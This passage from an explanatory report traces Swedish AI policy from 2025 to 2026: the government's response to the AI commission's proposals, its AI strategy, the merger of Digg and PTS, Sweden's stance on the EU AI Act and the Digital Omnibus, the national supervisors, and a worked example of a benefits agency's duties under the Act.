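On 19 November 2025, Rashid Farivar of the Sweden Democrats asked Slottner which of the 75 proposals the government had started or completed, which it was preparing and which it considered less urgent. He wanted the status of each proposal, with reasons, and Finansdepartementet had a week to answer. Farivar pointed out that Svanberg had described the proposals as a single system that the government should carry out in full. The commission had made the same argument in the roadmap, warning that carrying out half the proposals would not produce half the effect.

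Slottner answered on 26 November, exactly a year after the handover. In Finansdepartementet's *Svar på fråga 2025/26:219 av Rashid Farivar (SD)*, he listed the research bill, the digitalisation strategy and the budget package. From the package, he named the workshop, the AI factory in Linköping, IMY's sandbox, easier data sharing, the Digital Europe money and a "data steward" to guide others on handling data. He also mentioned the inquiry into privacy-enhancing technologies and said that the government would present an AI strategy in 2026. He wrote that many other questions were under preparation.

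Farivar had asked for an inventory, but Slottner listed achievements. He gave no total for any of the three groups and did not name any proposal that the government had set aside. He also left out the task force, the proposed AI safety institute and the money for adult education. A full answer would have been awkward for him because many of the proposals were other ministers' responsibility. But the commission had already put all 75 in one table, and the government had had a year to add the status of each.

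He ended by saying that Sweden must "continue" to be a pioneer in new technology, although Farivar had just reminded him that the country ranked 25th in AI.

As Slottner noted, Farivar's party had agreed the budget package with the government, and so shared responsibility for its size. Farivar still wanted stronger central control, and in a motion from the same parliamentary year, *En tillförlitlig, konkurrenskraftig och hållbar svensk AI-politik*, asked the Riksdag to support a task force in the Prime Minister's Office and a national AI plan.

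From the opposition, Malin Östh's complaint in February 2026 about the lack of money for training brought no new funds from Slottner.

### The AI strategy of February 2026

The AI strategy appeared almost a year after the date the commission had proposed. *Sweden's AI Strategy* (Government Offices of Sweden, 2026) sets the goal of being among the world's top ten AI nations and the ambition to lead the world in using AI in public administration. It gives no date for either and specifies no index for judging whether Sweden has reached the top ten. The workshop, by contrast, should be fully operational in 2030.

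The government also decided to review the strategy every year. It told Digg and PTS to support the work, whereas the commission had wanted its task force to supervise it from the Prime Minister's Office. The two agencies can collect reports and give advice, but they cannot settle disputes between ministries.

In the action plan, the government wrote that the measures took care of "large parts" of the commission's proposals, without saying how many. Some of the measures were older than the roadmap, such as the 2024 budget's funding for Cybercampus Sweden, a centre for cybersecurity research and training. Others were still intentions, including a policy on cloud services and a law requiring public bodies to make their data systems compatible. With an election seven months away, the government had little time to complete them.

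Most of the statuses below are from the action plan and therefore date from February 2026.

| Proposal | Commission's cost over five years (million kronor) | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy by spring 2025 | No extra cost | Adopted in February 2026 |
| Task force in the Prime Minister's Office | 175 | Not in the action plan; Slottner listed an "AI secretariat" |
| AI workshop | 2,145 | 200 million for 2026 and the same planned each year to 2030; first pilot by July 2026 |
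| Share of the cost of an AI factory | 805 | Partly funded in the 2026 budget; work under way in Linköping |
| Centres of excellence and research schools | 2,700 | Programme started, with at least 100 million a year planned for AI |
| Swedish share of Digital Europe projects | 850 | 100 million a year for six years from 2026 |
| Data steward | 20 | Funded; formal assignment still to come |
| AI safety institute | 200 | Not in the action plan |
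| AI in adult education and public libraries | 1,000 | No matching funds in the action plan |

The government mostly chose proposals that an existing agency or university could carry out. It was much less willing to create new bodies or pay for AI education for the general public. This approach was quicker and cheaper, but it did little to address the commission's main complaint that central leadership was weak.

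### Merging Digg and PTS

The government reorganised the agencies responsible for digital policy, although the commission had not proposed this. On 5 December 2024, nine days after the handover, the government asked Digg and PTS to work out how PTS could take over Digg's tasks (Regeringen, *Uppdrag att lämna förslag på organisationsförändring*, 2024).

Statskontoret, the government's expert agency on public management, advised against the merger. In *Organisationsförändring av Post- och telestyrelsen och Myndigheten för digital förvaltning* (2025), it argued that the two agencies largely worked in different sectors and that the benefits were unclear. It also warned that a merger could take time and energy away from the new digitalisation strategy, in which both had important tasks. Fackförbundet ST, a union with members at both agencies, also opposed the plan.

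The government went ahead with the merger, announcing it on 11 December 2025, according to VATupdate's *Sweden to merge Digg and PTS into new digitalization agency* (2025). It argued in *Uppdrag till Post- och telestyrelsen att förbereda ett inordnande* that a single agency could combine the skills of both, make digital infrastructure more resilient and speed up public-sector digitalisation. TechSverige's *The government's decision to merge PTS and Digg strengthens the work* supported the decision, provided that the new agency received a clear mandate and enough resources.

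Statskontoret's warning soon looked justified. Digg (2026) reported in March that resignations and requests for leave had clearly increased in the first quarter, and it expected to deliver less that year as a result. Staff were particularly worried about PTS's stricter rules on remote work. The two agencies estimated that the merger would cost about 29.7 million kronor in 2026. In January the government had also asked Digg to propose a national structure for cooperation on data and AI, so the agency was taking on new work while losing staff. The disruption and expense may be temporary, and any gains would come later.

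The merged agency, Digitaliseringsmyndigheten, will start work on 1 January 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Sweden's new Digitisation Authority gets logo* (2026). That is four weeks after Slottner left office.

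## What position did Slottner and Sweden take on the EU AI Act?

The Swedish government supported common European rules for AI, but from June 2025 it wanted to postpone the most demanding ones. Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson publicly called for the pause. Slottner, whose ministry handled the Act, publicly raised a different concern, that member states would interpret it in different ways.

### What the Act requires

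The AI Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour and treating them unfairly because of the score. High-risk systems are legal but must meet strict requirements, including documentation, testing and human oversight. They include parts of products such as medical devices and lifts, as well as systems used for certain purposes in eight areas listed in Annex III, among them education, employment, policing, migration and access to public benefits. Chatbots and deepfakes are mainly subject to transparency rules, and most other AI faces few or no requirements. Companies that make general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, have separate obligations.

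An agency's duties therefore depend on what it uses AI for. The Forest Agency probably has almost none when it uses AI to search for bark beetles. The Pensions Agency's chatbot must make clear to people that they are talking to a machine, and a system that helps decide who gets a benefit is high-risk. An agency also has more duties as a "provider", which develops a system or has one developed under its own name, than as a "deployer", which uses one.

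The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the rules on general-purpose models that August. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 in the Annex III areas and a year later for products.

### The negotiations and the Swedish presidency

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, eighteen months before Slottner took office, and the member states had nearly finished their version when he arrived. Telecom ministers adopted that version on 6 December 2022, seven weeks into his tenure. The annotated agenda (Riksdagen, 2022) lists him as the minister responsible for the item. Isabelle Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, noted that the Czech presidency called the final text "lengthy and complex".

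Sweden took over the six-month presidency of the Council, where the governments meet, on 1 January 2023. The country that holds the presidency chairs most ministerial meetings and negotiates with the European Parliament on the governments' behalf. Sweden could not start negotiating the AI Act until the Parliament had adopted its own position. In *Swedish Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, the law firm Bird & Bird expected a vote by the end of March, which would have left Sweden three months for talks. The Parliament voted on 14 June. The first round of negotiations took place the same day, and Spain, which held the next presidency, scheduled its own first round for 18 July, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence* (2023). Spain then led the hard bargaining, including over the large models that other AI products build on.

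Slottner chaired the telecom ministers' meeting in Luxembourg on 2 June 2023. The Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications)* (2023) lists the three main proposals before them, on broadband networks, compatible public IT systems and the security of connected products. The presidency also reported on the eID regulation, the Data Act and the ePrivacy regulation. The AI Act was not among the proposals or the reports. Slottner had formal responsibility for the Act at an important stage. But that responsibility began too late for him to shape the Council's text and ended before he could negotiate the final one, so it would be hard to trace any provision to him.

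The government publicly supported the Act once it was in force. Olle Thorell of the Social Democrats asked the foreign minister, Maria Malmer Stenergard, how Sweden was working for AI regulation that protected human rights. In Utrikesdepartementet's *AI, annan ny teknik och de mänskliga rättigheterna*, she described AI as both an opportunity and a risk for human rights and pointed to the uniform rules the Act would create.

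### Slottner's concern about 27 interpretations

Slottner made his clearest statement about the Act in late May 2025, when he briefed the Riksdag's committee on EU affairs about telecom networks before a Council meeting. Markus Selin, a Social Democrat, asked what the government meant by "harmonisation", and Slottner used the AI Act as an example. He said the previous Commission had produced a great many digital laws, and there was now a large risk that the 27 member states would apply and interpret them differently. According to the minutes (Riksdagen, 2025), he said people had seen this as a serious danger with the AI Act in particular. He told the committee that he therefore spoke "very much" at Council meetings about harmonising the law and cooperation between national authorities.

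A company that sells recruitment software in Sweden and Germany would understand his concern. One country's supervisor could consider the software high-risk while the other's does not. The company would then need two sets of documents for one product, and the common law would have done little for the single market.

Slottner wanted only limited harmonisation, and told the committee that Sweden should keep control of its radio spectrum. He agreed with Selin that technical standards were very important, and said Sweden was working on them with the United States and India as well as within the EU. He did not connect this with the missing standards for the AI Act or ask the committee to support a delay. Some member states were already hoping for a delay, and heise online's *AI Regulation* reported that the telecom ministers discussed a partial postponement in Luxembourg.

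### Kristersson's call for a pause

Kristersson went further in the last week of June 2025, when his office confirmed that he would raise the idea of pausing the Act's implementation at that week's summit of EU leaders. He was the first head of government to call for a pause, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure*. He called the rules "confusing" because they were taking effect before common standards existed.

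The standards matter because the Act is general. For example, it requires a high-risk system to be accurate enough for its purpose but doesn't give a figure or a test. European standards bodies are supposed to turn such requirements into procedures engineers can follow, and a company that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the corresponding requirement. Without a standard, the company has to decide for itself how much testing is enough, and it may not learn that its testing was inadequate until a supervisory authority tells it.

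A Commission spokesperson told Privacy Daily that the Commission remained "fully committed" to the Act's main goals, which included harmonised rules and safe AI systems on the European market. But the Commission was already preparing to simplify its digital laws, and the spokesperson said all options remained open. Earlier that month, the law firm DLA Piper had advised companies to keep working to the published timetable because nobody had formally proposed a postponement.

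Kristersson had a good argument about companies that had to prove compliance, but it is weaker for some other duties. An agency doesn't need a European standard to keep records of what its system does or to make sure a trained employee can overrule it. The people whose applications the system assesses would also wait longer for those protections.

Sweden was also behind. The Act required member states to name their supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025, but the Swedish government's inquiry into which authorities to choose had not reported by then. Swedish companies could not yet be sure which authority to ask how it would interpret the rules.

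Prime Minister Kristersson called for a pause, but Slottner is not on record as repeating that call. When Slottner received the inquiry's report on 6 October 2025, he presented the Act favourably in his slides. He wrote that common legislation reduces fragmentation and strengthens innovation, and that the goal is safe, ethical and fair AI. This fits what he had told the EU committee in May. He may still have agreed with Kristersson, since a minister can support a law and want more time to introduce it.

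### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. The package would tie the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards. The duties for Annex III systems would start six months after the Commission decided that adequate standards or guidelines existed, and no later than 2 December 2027. Those for products would start twelve months after the decision, and no later than 2 August 2028.

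Sweden was one of 14 member states that sent written comments by early December, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus and Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2025). Finansdepartementet's *Omnibus VII; regelförenklingar på det digitala området* (2025) set out the government's preliminary position for the Riksdag on 19 December. The government welcomed the later start because several of the high-risk rules were hard to apply without harmonised standards. Kristersson had made the same argument in June, in less careful language. But the government also suggested that the EU consider a fixed date. This was sensible, since under the Commission's model a company or agency could have learned only six months ahead when its duties would begin.

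The government also welcomed lighter documentation requirements and wider use of regulatory sandboxes. It wanted both changes that Swedish companies would notice and effective protection of personal data. The memorandum came from Slottner's ministry and gives the government's position, but it contains no statement by him.

Negotiators for the Council and the Parliament reached a deal in early May 2026, and the amendments entered into force on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The Annex III duties had been due to apply six days later. They now apply from 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Sweden had suggested fixed dates, and both of these are fixed, but that alone does not prove Swedish influence.

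In the recitals to their *digital omnibusförordning om AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council of the EU attributed the unexpectedly heavy compliance burden to delays in both the standards and the national arrangements for supervision and assessment. Kristersson had complained only about the standards. The Swedish government was responsible for Sweden's share of the delay in national arrangements.

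The Omnibus also changed several rules that matter to public agencies:

- **Staff knowledge.** Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support the development of that knowledge, which is a weaker duty. The Commission had wanted to go further and merely have governments encourage such measures.
- **Checks for bias.** Deployers can now, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards, process sensitive data such as ethnicity or health to find and correct bias. The recitals mention tools that score applications for public permits, which could shut some groups out of public services.
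- **New bans.** The Act now prohibits AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse. The Slovenian regulator's summary, AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, gives 2 December 2026 as the starting date, two days before Slottner left office.

Swedish technology companies had wanted the May deal to go further. In *Reducing double regulation of AI boosts Europe's competitiveness*, Fredrik Sand welcomed the deal on behalf of TechSverige because it removed duplicate rules for some sectors, but regretted that the position of medical technology and radio equipment was still unclear. He credited Arba Kokalari, a member of the European Parliament from Kristersson's party, with a key role in getting the government to take the right stance on simplification, and did not mention Slottner.

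### The Swedish inquiry

The AI Act applies directly in Sweden, so the Riksdag doesn't have to turn it into Swedish law. Like every member state, Sweden must still choose its supervisors, decide on penalties and set up at least one regulatory sandbox for testing new systems, separate from the one IMY already runs.

Sveriges Konsumenter, a federation of consumer groups, wrote to Slottner about these choices two weeks after the Act entered into force. In *Så kan Sveriges implementering av AI-förordningen stärka konsumentskyddet* (2024), the federation asked the government to make the Swedish Consumer Agency one of the authorities that protect fundamental rights under the Act. The government appointed an inquiry on 19 September 2024. The inquiry's experts and advisers came from bodies such as the police, the Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency, which would have to follow the rules themselves.

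The inquiry's report, SOU 2025:101, proposed a short new law and an ordinance, both taking effect on 2 August 2026 and containing only what the AI Act made necessary. Eleven market surveillance authorities, led by PTS, would check that systems on the market and in use followed the rules. Two notifying authorities, the Medical Products Agency and the accreditation body Swedac, would approve the organisations that test certain high-risk products. PTS would also run a sandbox open to all sectors. The Consumer Agency would be one of the supervisors for toys and protective equipment, a smaller role than the consumer groups had wanted.

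The Act lets each country decide whether its supervisors may fine public bodies. The inquiry thought they should be allowed to, with a maximum fine that depended on the type of breach. A supervisor could also issue a reprimand, or order an agency to correct a fault and attach a conditional fine. Only the courts' judicial work would be exempt. A fine against a state agency mostly moves money within the state, so its main effect would probably be publicity and pressure on the management. But if agencies were exempt, a company could be fined for a mistake that an agency could make without penalty.

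In *A sigh of relief for new AI rules?*, from the industry group TechSverige, Sand praised the inquiry for not adding Swedish requirements to the European ones, because extra requirements would have raised costs and created differences within the internal market. He supported the choice of PTS and wanted it to have enough money for guidance and the sandbox. He also agreed that public bodies should face sanctions, because "the risks of state abuse should not be downplayed".

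The more critical consultation responses mostly concerned gaps in the proposals. The Swedish Bar Association, Advokatsamfundet, wanted the government to consider what happens when a supervisor inspects an AI system containing information that clients have given their lawyers in confidence, an issue the inquiry had not examined. It had few other objections. PTS pointed out that its proposed power to issue detailed rules would not let it set fees for market surveillance.

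The inquiry wanted the Swedish penalty rules to refer to the AI Act in its original wording, so that people could know exactly what was punishable. Other references would follow EU amendments automatically. Region Dalarna (2026) supported this approach. The Omnibus has since added bans on intimate images and abuse material, so lawmakers would have to update the penalty rules to cover them.

The government handled police use of AI separately. On 19 December 2025 it published a memorandum proposing a permit process for the police, the Security Service and Customs when they use AI to identify people from recorded material, such as video. Bird & Bird describe the proposal as limited to targeted searches for people suspected or convicted of crimes.

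### Temporary supervisors

On 4 June 2026, two months before the proposed law was due to take effect, Regeringen's *Uppdrag att vara nationella behöriga myndigheter enligt AI-förordningen* (2026) temporarily assigned five agencies to act as Sweden's authorities under the Act, a quicker route than legislation. Finance minister Elisabeth Svantesson signed the decision. Swedac became a notifying authority, as did the Medical Products Agency in its own field. The four agencies other than Swedac divide supervision as follows.

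| Use of AI | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Public benefits, education, employment, critical infrastructure, emergency calls | PTS |
| Biometrics, law enforcement, migration, courts and democratic processes | IMY |
| Life and health insurance | Financial Supervisory Authority |
| Credit scoring | Financial Supervisory Authority within its own field, otherwise IMY |
| Medical devices | Medical Products Agency |
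| Radio equipment | PTS |

This follows the inquiry's plan but leaves out the agencies responsible for products such as toys and lifts, whose duties start last. The government also told PTS to set up the sandbox.

The government can name supervisors through an assignment, but the Instrument of Government requires an act of the Riksdag to give them a new power to fine companies. The government did not refer to any bill in its June decision. The amended AI Act applies regardless. The assignment ends on 31 December 2026, the day before PTS and Digg start work as a merged agency, and the new government needs a law or another decision to keep the supervisors in place after that.

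The funding was also modest. MLex reported in *Sweden's privacy watchdog to see budget increase for AI Act duties* (2026) that in April 2026 the government proposed one million kronor more for IMY because of its new duties. That pays for roughly one employee, and IMY's share of the work includes AI in policing, migration and the courts.

### An agency that assesses benefit claims with AI

Suppose the Social Insurance Agency buys a system that reads applications for a disability benefit and recommends whether to approve them. Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to judge whether someone is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them, so the system is high-risk even if an employee makes every final decision.

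Before using it, the agency has to assess the effects on fundamental rights. It must describe which groups the system will affect, what could go wrong for them and what it will do if that happens, and then notify PTS of the result. It must also register its use of the system in an EU database. Once the system is running, the agency has to:

- follow the provider's instructions and make sure that the data it enters are relevant
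- give the job of oversight to people with the training and authority to overrule the system
- monitor how the system works, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents
- tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide their case.

An applicant significantly affected by the decision can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. If the agency builds the system itself, it also takes on the provider's duties. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of the training data, write the technical documentation and show that the system meets the requirements before putting it into use.

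A simpler tool might be exempt from these duties. The Act makes an exception for systems that only prepare material for a human assessment and pose no significant risk, so the agency could argue that software for sorting medical certificates by date is not high-risk. The exception never applies to systems that profile individuals. A model that selects claims for fraud checks is harder to classify, because whether choosing a case for inspection counts as judging eligibility is debatable.

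PTS supervises this use of AI under the temporary assignment, and IMY supervises the handling of personal data. The high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027, the date Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives for systems that control access to essential services. Data protection law, the AI Act's bans and the ordinary Swedish rules on giving reasons for decisions already apply.

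Systems already in use by that date have longer to comply. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply, unless the design changed significantly before then, and the Omnibus kept a grace period for existing systems. On those terms, an agency that introduced its system in November 2027 and didn't significantly change the design could use it for more than two and a half years before it had to meet the requirements for high-risk systems.
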